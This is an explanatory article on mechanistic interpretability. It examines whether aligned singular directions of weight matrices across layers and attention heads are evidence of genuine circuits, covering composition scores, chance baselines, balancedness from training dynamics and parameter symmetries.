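# Do Aligned Singular Directions Across Layers Mark Genuine Computational Pathways?

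## What the claim says and how alignment is measured

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Most of the computation in each layer is multiplication by a weight matrix, a grid of numbers set during training. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study these numbers, and the signals that pass through them, to try to work out the procedure a trained network carries out. They use the word "circuit" for a small group of components, often in different layers, that together do one identifiable part of that procedure.

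To find a circuit, researchers usually run the network on many inputs, record its internal signals and interfere with them to see how its behavior changes. Some have proposed finding pathways from the weights alone, without running the network. The singular value decomposition (SVD) splits each weight matrix into pairs of directions, one that the matrix reads from its input and one that it writes to its output. If layer A writes along a direction that layer B reads, they argue, then A and B form a pathway.

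### Splitting a matrix into directions

A layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a weight matrix A with rows (6, −4) and (8, 3). This matrix maps (1, 0) to (6, 8), which is 10 times the unit vector (0.6, 0.8), and maps (0, 1) to (−4, 3), which is 5 times the unit vector (−0.8, 0.6). The two inputs are at right angles, and so are the two outputs, so these vectors give the SVD of A, which writes A as the sum of two pieces. The first piece takes the input's component along (1, 0), multiplies it by 10, and outputs the result along (0.6, 0.8). The second takes the component along (0, 1), multiplies it by 5, and outputs the result along (−0.8, 0.6).

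Every matrix splits up this way, as W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, where the v's are the input directions (right singular vectors), the u's are the output directions (left singular vectors), and the σ's are the strengths (singular values), sorted from largest to smallest. The input directions are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The example is simple because its input directions lie along the axes. In a trained network, the input and output directions usually don't, and each one mixes many coordinates.

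Each piece takes the component of the incoming vector along v, multiplies it by σ, and outputs that multiple of u. Flipping the signs of u and v together doesn't change what the piece does, so the sign of a singular direction means nothing on its own. People who compare directions across layers therefore use the absolute value of the cosine.

### Alignment between neighbouring layers

Suppose a second layer, B, follows A and has the rows (6, 8) and (−4, 3). Its input directions are (0.6, 0.8), with strength 10, and (−0.8, 0.6), with strength 5, which are also the output directions of A. Alignment is the absolute cosine between an output direction of one layer and an input direction of a later one. It is 1 when the two lie on the same line, as each matching pair does here, and 0 when they are at right angles. Signals along (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore pass through both layers without mixing.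 The first goes through the stronger piece of each layer and comes out 100 times larger, and the second goes through the weaker pieces and comes out 25 times larger.

If we replace B with a matrix C whose rows are (10, 0) and (0, 5), the strengths stay the same, but the input directions are now the axes. The strongest output direction of A has an alignment of 0.6 with the strongest input direction of C and 0.8 with the weaker one, so its signal splits across both pieces of C instead of following a single pathway.

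Layers of realistic width have many such cosines, which can be arranged in a table. *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2021) calls this table the alignment matrix and defines it as V₂ᵀU₁, the second layer's input directions multiplied by the first layer's output directions. Analysts differ over which entries to examine. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) tracks the diagonal, which pairs the strongest direction in one layer with the strongest in the other, the second strongest with the second strongest, and so on. Someone looking for circuits is more likely to search the whole table for its largest entry, which may be large by chance because there are so many entries.

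*A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (Lee, 2026) describes two neighbouring layers as aligned when the strongest output patterns of one become the strongest input patterns of the next. Lee's networks are 256 neurons wide, so a pair of neighbouring hidden layers has 256 × 256, or 65,536, cosines to inspect. Unlike the toy example, these networks apply a rectified linear unit (ReLU) between one matrix and the next. The ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so the vector that the second matrix receives is generally different from the vector that the first one produces.

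### Alignment between distant attention heads

In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, components many layers apart can connect directly. The model breaks text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Every component adds its output to this vector, and every later component reads from the total. In GPT-2 small, a model OpenAI released in 2019 and interpretability researchers have studied ever since, the residual stream has 768 dimensions.

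Components only add to the stream, so what a component writes in layer 3 is still there in layer 9 unless something in between cancels it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) derives virtual weights from this property. A virtual weight is the product of an early component's output matrix and a late component's input matrix, and it describes the direct linear effect of the first component on the second. It exists for any two layers, however far apart. The calculation leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, but analysts can fold most of that step into the weights. The rest is a single factor that varies with the input and scales everything a component reads by the same amount.

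Attention heads, the components that matter most here, move information from one token position to another. Each head has two matrices. The QK matrix determines where the head attends, with xᵀW_QK y setting how strongly it attends from a position with stream vector x to an earlier position with stream vector y. The OV matrix determines what the head copies. The head adds W_OV y to the stream at the attending position, in proportion to the attention. Both matrices are 768 × 768 in GPT-2 small, but each head projects its input down to 64 dimensions, so the SVD of either matrix has at most 64 nonzero singular values. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) used this decomposition to look for links between heads.

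An earlier head writes along the output directions of its OV matrix. That signal can change a later head's queries (through the query side of its QK matrix), its keys (through the key side), or what it copies (through its OV matrix). Elhage and colleagues named these Q-, K- and V-composition. The QK matrix reads from the residual stream on both sides and doesn't write to it, so for Q-composition the analyst transposes the matrix before taking its input directions. Otherwise, alignment means the same for two heads as for two neighbouring layers.

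### The composition score

Two heads with 64 pieces each give 4,096 cosines for every type of composition. Elhage and colleagues introduced a single number to stand for the lot, the composition score:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

Here W is the OV matrix of the earlier head and R is the matrix through which the later head reads: W_QK for keys, its transpose for queries, and W_OV for values. The double bars mean the Frobenius norm, which measures a matrix's size as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score lies between 0 and 1. By default, Elhage and colleagues also subtracted the value that random matrices of the same shapes would give.

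Elhage and colleagues tried the score on a two-layer transformer made only of attention heads. It showed strong K-composition between one first-layer head, which attends mostly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads. Those second-layer heads were induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever came after it. To do that, they need to know which token preceded each position, and the first-layer head supplies this information. The strong composition therefore reflected a real mechanism. The case for that mechanism did not rest on the score, because Elhage and colleagues also fed the model a repeating sequence of random tokens and saw the heads attend where induction heads should. This second test mattered because the composition diagram they first published came from a software bug that calculated a different quantity. The corrected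 diagram kept the main link and showed more composition elsewhere than they had thought.

How does the score relate to the cosines? Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, proves a neat identity:

C² = Σ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

The angle θₖₗ lies between the reader's k-th input direction and the writer's l-th output direction. The weight pₖ is the k-th piece's share of the reader's total squared strength, and qₗ is the l-th piece's share of the writer's. The squared score, C², is therefore an average of squared alignments, weighted toward stronger pieces. In the toy example, the squared strengths are 100 and 25, so the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. For A followed by B, C² is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and the score is about 0.82. For A followed by C, the score is about 0.67.

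A and B can match perfectly and still have a composition score below 1, because a score of 1 also requires each matrix to consist of a single piece. The score therefore measures concentration as well as matching. In Wang's extreme example, two identity matrices pass on every signal intact, but their squared score is only 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. This is exactly the average for matrices in random orientations. Wang considers this result correct because a pair that couples equally over every direction shows no selective alignment. That is reasonable, but it means that a score near this average is poor evidence that two components are unconnected.

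Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, object to the weighting. A few strong directions can dominate the score, and the score shifts when analysts preprocess the model's weights in ways meant only to simplify them. Their projection kernel ignores the strengths and sums the squared cosines between the two 64-dimensional subspaces that the heads use. Merullo and colleagues kept the composition score but applied it to one piece of a head at a time. When it compares two single pieces, the score equals their alignment.

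### Why the inference attracts people

Merullo and colleagues write that known interactions between heads in different layers "can be predicted via analysis of their weight matrices alone". They supported this with experiments that removed or altered the directions in question. The inference is appealing even without such experiments, because what researchers learn by running a model depends on the inputs they choose. A circuit that matters only on untested inputs will not show up in the recordings, but its weights can still be inspected.

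Wang's method is also fast. It scores every eligible pair of components in GPT-2 small, including individual neurons, in 15 seconds on one consumer graphics card. A model with 6.9 billion parameters takes 11 minutes. Tracing a single circuit by experiment can take a research team months, and that work would be unnecessary if the weights gave the same answer.

### Possible, used and functional connections

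The word "pathway" is ambiguous, and this causes much of the disagreement. Someone who says that two components are connected may mean any of three things, each of which needs its own evidence.

A connection between two components is possible if some of a suitable signal at the first would get through to the second. The weights alone can establish this, at least where no nonlinearity intervenes. They can also rule out a direct connection. If the composition score is exactly zero, the product RW is zero, so nothing the writer puts into the stream reaches the reader directly, though a third component could still relay it.

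A connection is used if it carries a signal on real inputs, and showing this requires running the model and recording what happens. Wang writes that a map made from weights "charts potential connectivity, not traffic". For example, the writer may never be active in the contexts where the reader would respond.

A connection is functional if changing its signal changes the model's behaviour in the way the proposed circuit predicts. Testing this requires an intervention. In an ablation, the researcher removes a component or direction, or fixes it at its average value. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an internal signal with its value from a different input. The change in behaviour must match the prediction because damaging enough of a network will change its behaviour somehow, so a change alone is weak evidence of what the damaged part did.

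A connection can meet one of these grades and fail another. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a note from the Transformer Circuits Thread, describes a one-layer transformer in which the token "IN" has its largest direct virtual weight to the output "utions". In the training set, "utions" never follows "IN", although the pair looks like part of a word. The weight affects the model's output about a thousand times less than the most effective weights from the same token, and that small effect makes the predictions worse. The note attributes the weight to crowding. The model represents thousands of tokens and features in a stream of 256 dimensions, so some overlap and end up joined by weights that serve no purpose. The researchers had earlier found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's commercial model, whose two ends were never active together across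 millions of tokens.

In the same one-layer model, a feature that responds to Chinese text has its largest weights to fragments of Chinese characters, and those weights are helpful, not misleading. But helpful and misleading weights can't be told apart by looking at the weights alone. These examples concern connections between tokens, features and outputs, not singular directions, but singular directions pass through the same residual stream, which many features share.

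### What a match is worth as evidence

Alignment is evidence for a pathway only to the extent that it is more likely when the pathway exists than when it does not. People tend to check that real circuits show alignment, but not how often alignment appears without a pathway.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one pair of components in ten is functionally connected, and that 90% of connected pairs have an alignment above some threshold. If 60% of unconnected pairs are also above it, then observing an alignment above the threshold raises the probability of a connection from 10% to about 14%. If only 1% of unconnected pairs are above it, the probability rises to about 91%. The two cases differ only in how often pairs without a pathway are aligned.

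Chance is the easiest source of such false matches to calculate. In many dimensions, two random directions are nearly always close to perpendicular. In d dimensions, their cosine has mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, and Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013), in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres*, prove that the suitably rescaled angles approach a normal distribution as the dimension grows. In 256 dimensions, the standard deviation is 1/16 and the mean absolute cosine is about 0.05. An alignment of 0.3 between two directions that the researcher chose before measuring is almost five standard deviations from zero, too far for chance to be a serious explanation.

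But researchers often do not pick the directions beforehand. They compute the whole table and report the best entry, and the best of many random cosines is much larger than a typical one. Wang gives the exact formula for the chance that a random cosine exceeds a given size, which can be used to calculate the median best match for a search of any size. For 64 × 64 random pairs in 768 dimensions, the median is roughly 0.14, nearly five times the average for a single pair.

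| What the researcher compares | Dimensions | Pairs searched | Typical absolute cosine from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two directions picked beforehand | 256 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Two directions picked beforehand | 768 | 1 | 0.03 |
| Best match between two layers 256 neurons wide | 256 | 65,536 | 0.27 |
| Best match between two heads of GPT-2 small | 768 | 4,096 | 0.14 |
| Best match over all eligible head pairs of GPT-2 small, one type of composition | 768 | about 39 million | 0.20 |
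| Best match over all eligible neuron pairs of GPT-2 small | 768 | about 623 million | 0.22 |

The inflation slows as the search grows, because the best match's cosine rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of pairs. Cai and colleagues derive the limiting distribution of this maximum and point to the same problem in statistics, where a researcher who screens enough unrelated variables will find two that correlate. Searching over mixtures of directions inflates the best match much more than searching over the directions themselves. If any combination of directions is allowed within each of two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream, the best-matching pair will have a cosine of around 0.55 by chance alone.

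A reported alignment of 0.2 could be strong evidence against chance or no evidence at all, depending on how many pairs the researcher searched to find it. Chance is also the weakest alternative explanation, because even unrelated components of a trained network are not random directions. If two components both use the same 50 dimensions of the residual stream, the standard deviation of their cosine by chance is 1/√50, or 0.14, compared with 0.036 across all 768 dimensions. Training can also align the singular directions of neighbouring layers regardless of the task, through a condition called balancedness. Wang therefore uses the random baseline to describe a model as a whole, and selects individual connections by comparing each pair with other trained pairs of the same type, the same number of layers apart.

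## Why training aligns neighbouring layers whatever the task

The simplest setting for balancedness is a linear network, which has no nonlinearity between its layers. A linear network with two layers maps an input x to W₂W₁x, so it can represent only what the single matrix W₂W₁ could. Training it is still a nonlinear problem, because the two matrices multiply each other, but theorists can solve it by hand. They have found that gradient descent tends to match the singular directions of neighbouring layers, for reasons that have little to do with what the network is learning.

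The first layer's output Gram matrix, W₁W₁ᵀ, has that layer's output directions as its eigenvectors and its squared strengths as its eigenvalues. The second layer's input Gram matrix, W₂ᵀW₂, holds the same information about that layer's input directions. The layers are balanced when the two are equal:

W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ

Equal matrices have the same eigenvectors and eigenvalues, so balanced layers have matching directions and equal strengths. If some strengths are tied, the directions are not unique, but we can choose them to match. The toy matrices A and B are balanced, since AAᵀ and BᵀB both have the rows (52, 36) and (36, 73).

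### What gradient descent conserves

The loss, L, measures the network's error on its training data. In a linear network it depends on the weights only through the product W = W₂W₁. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to this product, the chain rule gives the gradient for each layer:

∂L/∂W₁ = W₂ᵀG and ∂L/∂W₂ = GW₁ᵀ

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Each matrix moves against its own gradient, so dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀG and dW₂/dt = −GW₁ᵀ. Now multiply the first equation on the right by W₁ᵀ and the second on the left by W₂ᵀ. Both right-hand sides become −W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ, and therefore

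W₂ᵀ(dW₂/dt) = (dW₁/dt)W₁ᵀ

Adding each side to its own transpose gives the rate of change of W₂ᵀW₂ on the left and of W₁W₁ᵀ on the right. The two Gram matrices change at the same rate, so their difference, D = W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ, never changes. The inputs and labels (the target outputs) affect training only through G, which no longer appears in the equation, so this holds whatever the task.

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, found this law for a single mode, a chain of matched directions with strength a in one layer and b in the next. They showed that a² − b² stays constant and traced this to a symmetry in which doubling a and halving b leaves the product ab, and hence the error, unchanged. They assumed squared error, inputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable, and layers that start out aligned. The matrix version above holds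 without these assumptions.

A constant D produces alignment when the weights start small, because D then stays small while they grow. Suppose every strength in both layers starts at 0.01 or less. Then no eigenvalue of D is ever larger than 0.0001 in size. If the first layer reaches strengths of 1 and 0.5, its squared strengths are 1 and 0.25, which differ by 0.75. D can then turn the second layer's input directions away from the first layer's output directions by at most about 0.0001/0.75 radians, which is less than a hundredth of a degree. This guarantee doesn't cover directions whose strengths never grow much beyond their starting size.

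The argument is weaker when the initial weights are larger. Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, note that common initialization schemes give layers similar overall sizes, but layers of similar size can still have different Gram matrices. In two square layers with independent random entries at the usual scale, D starts out nearly as large as the Gram matrices themselves, and gradient flow does not shrink it. The layers then align only if their weights grow far beyond their initial size or if something other than gradient flow reduces D.

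### Weight decay removes the imbalance

Weight decay, a standard part of training, does reduce it. In its simplest form it adds a penalty on large weights, so that training minimises

L(W₂W₁) + (λ/2)(‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖²)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. At a stationary point both gradients are zero:

W₂ᵀG + λW₁ = 0 and GW₁ᵀ + λW₂ = 0

Multiplying the first equation on the right by W₁ᵀ gives W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ = −λW₁W₁ᵀ. Multiplying the second on the left by W₂ᵀ gives W₂ᵀGW₁ᵀ = −λW₂ᵀW₂. The left-hand sides are equal, so W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ exactly. *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers* (Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald, 2024) states this result for every stationary point of any differentiable loss with λ above zero. The result doesn't depend on the starting weights, the data or the labels.

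Neighbouring layers also become balanced before training finishes. Under gradient flow, D would stay constant without the penalty, which adds −2λD to its rate of change, so D shrinks in proportion to e^(−2λt). For ordinary gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0005, D falls by about 63% every 10,000 steps. Kobayashi and colleagues checked the prediction by fitting a product of two 5 × 5 matrices to a fixed target, and found that the imbalance decayed exponentially at a rate proportional to λ.

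Training that penalises total squared weight aligns neighbouring layers because aligned and balanced layers produce a given product with the smallest penalty. If the first layer's output has a component along a direction that the second layer maps to zero, the weight behind that component adds to the penalty without affecting the final output. Unequal strengths along a shared direction also raise the penalty, because a² + b² is smallest, for a fixed product ab, when a and b are equal. *On Alignment in Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Radhakrishnan, Nichani et al., 2020) proves that aligned and balanced layers achieve the minimum for any fixed product of two matrices.

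Language models usually train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's gradient separately and applies weight decay as a separate step. The exponential guarantee does not apply to it. Kobayashi and colleagues still saw the imbalance vanish when they used AdamW to train a two-layer, attention-only transformer to recall paired tokens, with 5% of the labels replaced by random ones to add noise. The imbalance vanished faster with stronger weight decay. Within a head, the value matrix balanced with the output matrix, and the query matrix with the key matrix. The matrices in each pair multiply directly, as the derivation requires, to form the OV and QK matrices respectively.

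### Longer chains and where the argument stops

The same cancellation occurs for every pair of neighbouring layers in a deeper linear network. Arora, Cohen and Hazan (2018) prove this in *On the Optimization of Deep Networks* for any number of layers and any differentiable loss. The gradient for layer j is G multiplied on the left by the transposes of all later layers and on the right by those of all earlier layers. Multiplying the gradient for layer j on the right by Wⱼᵀ therefore gives the same matrix as multiplying the gradient for layer j + 1 on the left by Wⱼ₊₁ᵀ. Each neighbouring pair thus has a conserved difference, and a network that starts balanced stays balanced, with or without weight decay. Arora and colleagues add that starting weights near zero are only approximately balanced.

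The calculation with weight decay extends in the same way. *Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) proves that, for a chain of layers whose input features are also trainable, all the layers have the same rank at every critical point, and each layer's input directions are the output directions of the layer before. *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the imbalance also decays exponentially in a partly nonlinear network, where a stack of linear layers is followed by a differentiable nonlinear function.

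Du and colleagues' conservation law for D requires only that no nonlinearity separates the two layers; the rest of the network can be nonlinear. With a ReLU between the layers, they can prove only a weaker rule, which conserves one number per neuron and does not determine any directions.

The derivation also requires the second matrix to receive only what the first one produces. Residual connections break this condition. If the second layer receives x + W₁x instead of W₁x, the gradient for W₂ gains a term from x that has no counterpart in the gradient for W₁, so D is no longer constant. The same problem arises for two attention heads in different layers of a transformer, because the later head reads the whole residual stream, not only what the earlier head wrote. Balancedness can therefore explain alignment between matrices that multiply directly, even without a genuine pathway, but these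 theorems give no reason to expect alignment between the OV matrix of one head and the QK matrix of another. Alignment between distant heads needs a different explanation, which could be a genuine pathway or something else.

### A single output makes every layer rank one

In *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) prove an especially strong form of alignment for linear networks that have a single output and sort inputs into two classes. The data must be linearly separable, meaning that a flat boundary can put every training example on the correct side. The loss must keep falling towards zero as the network becomes more confident, as the standard logistic loss does. The network must also start with a nonzero gradient and a loss no higher than that of a network that always outputs zero.

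Under gradient flow, the weights then grow without limit. Each layer's weight matrix, divided by its norm, approaches a rank-one matrix uvᵀ, and the alignment between each layer's output direction and the next layer's input direction approaches 1. Ji and Telgarsky show similar results for ordinary gradient descent when the step size shrinks on a suitable schedule.

Their proof uses the conservation law. The last layer has one output, so its matrix is a single row and can have only one piece. If the layers start balanced, every earlier layer must have the same nonzero strengths as the last, which leaves each of them with one piece as well. If they don't start balanced, the imbalance stays fixed while the weights grow. Ji and Telgarsky bound the alignment between the top directions of layers k and k + 1 by

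alignment² ≥ 1 − c/s²

where s is the current top strength of layer k + 1 and c depends only on the starting weights. If c is 1 and s reaches 10, the alignment is at least 0.995.

### When directions stay matched

Radhakrishnan and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They find that alignment is usually not an invariant of training for networks with several outputs. Their strict definition requires that the layers match exactly after every finite step of gradient descent, that the directions between the layers never change, and that the network reach zero training error.

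For squared error and at least three square layers, they prove that some starting point gives this invariance if and only if one set of input directions diagonalises the correlations among the inputs and, paired with some set of output directions, also diagonalises the correlations between inputs and labels. Data meet this condition when the network learns to reproduce its input or factorises a fixed matrix, but not in general. In their experiments, the invariance fails for classification with several classes. With a single output, the invariance is possible for any data and any loss, provided that gradient descent can bring the loss to zero.

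Radhakrishnan and colleagues rule out shared directions that stay fixed. This is compatible with the result of Arora and colleagues, because balanced layers can stay matched while their shared directions turn. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also prove that alignment is impossible in linear networks with constrained layers once the training set is large enough relative to the number of free weights in a layer. Convolutional layers are constrained in this sense because they reuse the same small set of weights across an image.

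Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, prove that gradient flow preserves balance but does not in general preserve alignment without balance. In the toy example, we could change the strengths of B from 10 and 5 to 20 and 1 and keep its directions. Each matching pair would still have an alignment of 1, but D would no longer be zero. When the directions match but the strengths don't, the shared directions are eigenvectors of D, and they are unique if the eigenvalues of D are all different. Gradient flow keeps D fixed, so if training on the data turns those directions, the layers are no longer aligned.

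Balance implies that two adjacent linear layers have equal strengths as well as matching directions. Researchers can therefore compare the strengths of aligned layers, and if these are very different, balance alone did not produce the alignment.

### Large steps also favour balance

D is constant only when training steps are infinitely small, but real training takes finite steps. For example, suppose a network with one weight per layer, a and b, must learn the product ab = 5 under the loss ½(ab − 5)². Each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r², where r is the current error, ab − 5, and η is the step size. This factor is almost 1 when the steps are tiny, but with larger steps the gap shrinks as long as some error remains.

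*Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability* (Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to compare three regimes. Gradient flow keeps the gap constant. For gradient descent, the result depends on whether the step size exceeds the stability limit, beyond which the weights can no longer settle at the minimum. Just below the limit, the gap shrinks only until the error reaches zero. Beyond the limit, the weights keep oscillating around the target, so the error never settles at zero and the gap keeps shrinking until it vanishes.

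They extend the last result to deep linear networks that learn a fixed target matrix. Their theorem requires small starting weights and a step size within a certain window, which for two layers and a target strength of 5 runs from 0.2 to about 0.28. It covers only the strengths and assumes that the singular directions have already stopped moving. In the start they analyse, the last layer is zero and every other layer is a small multiple of the identity, and the directions stop moving after a single step. For a short time that network has aligned directions but unequal strengths, and the large steps then even out the strengths.

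### A network fitted to noise aligns too

Suppose a researcher trains two copies of a linear network from the same starting weights, one on correct labels and the other on the same labels shuffled at random. Under gradient flow without weight decay, D is identical in the two copies at every moment. With weight decay, both copies end up exactly balanced if they converge, and every surviving output direction of one layer has an alignment of 1 with an input direction of the next. The researcher could not tell from the alignments alone which copy had learned something true about the data.

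Even the theorem of Ji and Telgarsky, which requires separable data, covers random labels in many cases. If the training inputs are linearly independent, as they typically are when they have more dimensions than there are examples, then any assignment of two labels to them is linearly separable, even one made by coin flips. The layers still become rank one and aligned when they learn a boundary that separates these random labels.

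The data do affect how quickly neighbouring layers align. Saxe and colleagues show that the time a network takes to learn a mode is inversely proportional to the strength of the corresponding correlation between inputs and labels. Shuffling usually weakens the strongest correlations, so a network trained on shuffled labels may take longer to grow its weights and therefore to align. If training stops early, alignment might carry some information about the labels, but so would the size of the weights. At convergence with weight decay, the alignment is the same in both copies, so observing it does not change the odds, and the 10% chance in the earlier example with invented numbers would remain 10%.

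### What the aligned modes do

It is tempting to conclude that this alignment is a side effect of training with no functional meaning. For linear networks, that goes too far. When the layers are aligned, the directions between them cancel in the product, and what remains is the SVD of the whole network:

W₂W₁ = S₁u₁v₁ᵀ + S₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Here v is an input direction of the first layer, u is an output direction of the second layer, and S is the product of the two layers' strengths for that mode. Nothing else contributes to the output. Saxe and colleagues describe the same property in deeper networks, where a change to one mode in any layer reaches the output "without mixing into other modes".

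Deleting one mode from either layer removes only that mode's term from the sum. In the toy example, deleting the stronger piece of A cuts the first signal's amplification from 100 to 0 and leaves the second's at 25. The pathway therefore meets all three grades of connection set out earlier. It is possible, real inputs use it whenever they have a component along v, and removing it changes the output by the predicted amount.

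Under weight decay, substituting the aligned modes into the stationarity equations gives uᵀGv = −λ for every surviving mode. Strengthening such a mode slightly would lower the training loss at a rate of λ, and only the weight penalty keeps it from growing. If the loss is convex in the network's output, as squared error and cross-entropy are, deleting a mode of strength S therefore raises the training loss by at least λS. Kobayashi and colleagues work out which modes survive under squared error when the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance and the hidden layer is wide enough. At a stable solution, training discards every mode whose correlation strength in the data is below λ and reduces the others by λ.

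The same is true of the network trained on shuffled labels. Its modes carry its whole input-output map, and deleting one makes it worse at reproducing those labels, though the deletion might improve its predictions on new data. A pathway can therefore do something in the network without capturing a real regularity in the world. Critics who point to networks fitted to noise have shown only that alignment can't establish whether a pathway captures such a regularity.

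But alignment doesn't help much with the first question either. In a balanced linear network, every mode has an alignment of 1, whether it contributes most of the output or almost none of it. The modes differ in their strength, S, which a researcher can read from the SVD of the product W₂W₁ without comparing the layers.

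## When singular directions are not fixed by the function

The function computed by a two-layer linear network depends only on the product of its weight matrices, W₂W₁. For any invertible matrix S, replacing W₁ with SW₁ and W₂ with W₂S⁻¹ changes both layers but not their product. Such a change, which alters the weights but not the function, is called a parameter symmetry. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the symmetries that different architectures allow.

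If two networks give the same output on every input but have different alignments, the difference has nothing to do with the computation. So before treating an alignment as evidence of a pathway, we need to know which symmetries the network has and whether they change the alignment.

### Rescaling a neuron

A ReLU between the layers removes most, but not all, of this freedom. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. We can therefore multiply all of a neuron's incoming weights by c and divide all its outgoing weights by c without changing what the network does.

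If both layers are diag(2, 1), the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the network maps an input (x₁, x₂) to (4·ReLU(x₁), ReLU(x₂)). The strongest output direction of the first layer and the strongest input direction of the second are both (1, 0), so their alignment is 1. Multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 1/4 and its outgoing weights by 4 changes the layers to diag(1/2, 1) and diag(8, 1). The outputs stay the same, because 8·ReLU(x₁/2) = 4·ReLU(x₁). But the strongest output direction of the first layer is now (0, 1), while the strongest input direction of the second is still (1, 0), so the alignment falls to 0.

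In this example only the ranking of the directions has changed, and a search of the whole table of cosines would still find two perfect matches, because both matrices are diagonal. The matches can disappear when the matrices are not diagonal, as with the earlier toy matrices A and B, whose directions all match. With a ReLU between them, doubling the first neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights gives a first layer with rows (12, −8) and (8, 3) and a second layer with rows (3, 8) and (−2, 3). The angle from the first axis changes from 53° to 23° for the first layer's strongest output direction, and from 53° to 75° for the second layer's strongest input direction. The alignment of this pair drops from 1 to 0.63, and the best match anywhere in the table is 0.78. The composition score falls from 0.82 to 0.66, because the product of the matrices is the same but the product of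 their norms has grown.

Other nonlinearities leave less freedom to change the weights without changing the function. Zhao and colleagues report that, under known conditions, two tanh networks that compute the same function differ only in the order of their neurons and in sign flips. Both changes apply the same rotation or reflection to the two layers, so the alignments stay the same. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) lists only reordering for GELU, the activation that GPT-2 uses.

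The problem returns in newer, Llama-style models, whose feed-forward blocks use SwiGLU. Each hidden unit in this design multiplies a nonlinear gate by a linear term. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that one can scale the linear term by c and the unit's outgoing weights by 1/c, leaving the gate alone, without changing the block's output. This rescaling changes the alignment between the matrices on either side of the hidden units. It also changes the second matrix's output singular directions in the residual stream, and so their alignment with later attention heads. Each unit's outgoing weight vector changes only in length, so cosines between individual neurons stay the same.

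### Changes inside an attention head

An attention head in GPT-2 small uses the matrices W_Q and W_K to turn each stream vector into a query and a key, each with 64 entries. It scores a pair of positions by taking the dot product of a query and a key, so W_Q and W_K affect the scores only through their product W_QK = W_QᵀW_K. Replacing W_Q with SW_Q and W_K with (S⁻¹)ᵀW_K leaves this product unchanged for any invertible 64 × 64 matrix S. The same freedom exists between the value matrix W_V and the output matrix W_O, whose product is W_OV.

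Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the free parameters. S has 4,096 entries, and the query and key matrices of one head have 98,304 weights, so about 4% of the degrees of freedom in these weights have no effect. That is enough to make the singular directions of the separate matrices arbitrary. For example, we can choose S so that the 64 rows of W_Q become unit vectors at right angles to each other. Every strength of W_Q is then 1, and its singular directions are no longer unique. An alignment between one head's W_O and a later head's W_Q is therefore not a fact about what the heads do.

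The ambiguity in the separate matrices does not affect the QK and OV products or their singular directions. Theus and colleagues therefore treat the products as the canonical description of a head, and Merullo and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by decomposing the products instead of the separate matrices.

A theorem in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) largely rules out any other symmetry that would change the QK and OV products. It requires all of the matrices to have full rank and no two heads to share a QK product, conditions that almost all weights satisfy. Two attention layers of the basic kind then compute the same function only if they differ at most in the order of their heads and in invertible changes inside those heads. A layer's function therefore determines every head's QK and OV products.

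This assumes that the layer can receive any input. GPT-2 first applies layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of the vector's entries. If we fold the later rescaling into the weights, the entries of the layer's input always sum to zero. We can then add any multiple of the all-ones row to any row of W_QK without changing any attention scores, but this changes the SVD. Analysts can remove this freedom by deleting the all-ones component from every matrix that reads from the residual stream.

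### Changes to the residual stream

Distant heads communicate through the residual stream, so the symmetries of the stream matter most for claims about them. *SliceGPT* (2024) showed that a transformer with RMSNorm computes the same function if we rotate every vector in the stream by the same rotation Q and adjust the weights to compensate. This works because RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which rotation doesn't change. As *ARO* (2026) notes, the embeddings, every layer and the output matrix must all share the rotation, so we cannot rotate one layer relative to another. An output direction u becomes Qu and an input direction v becomes Qv, so the cosine between them doesn't change.

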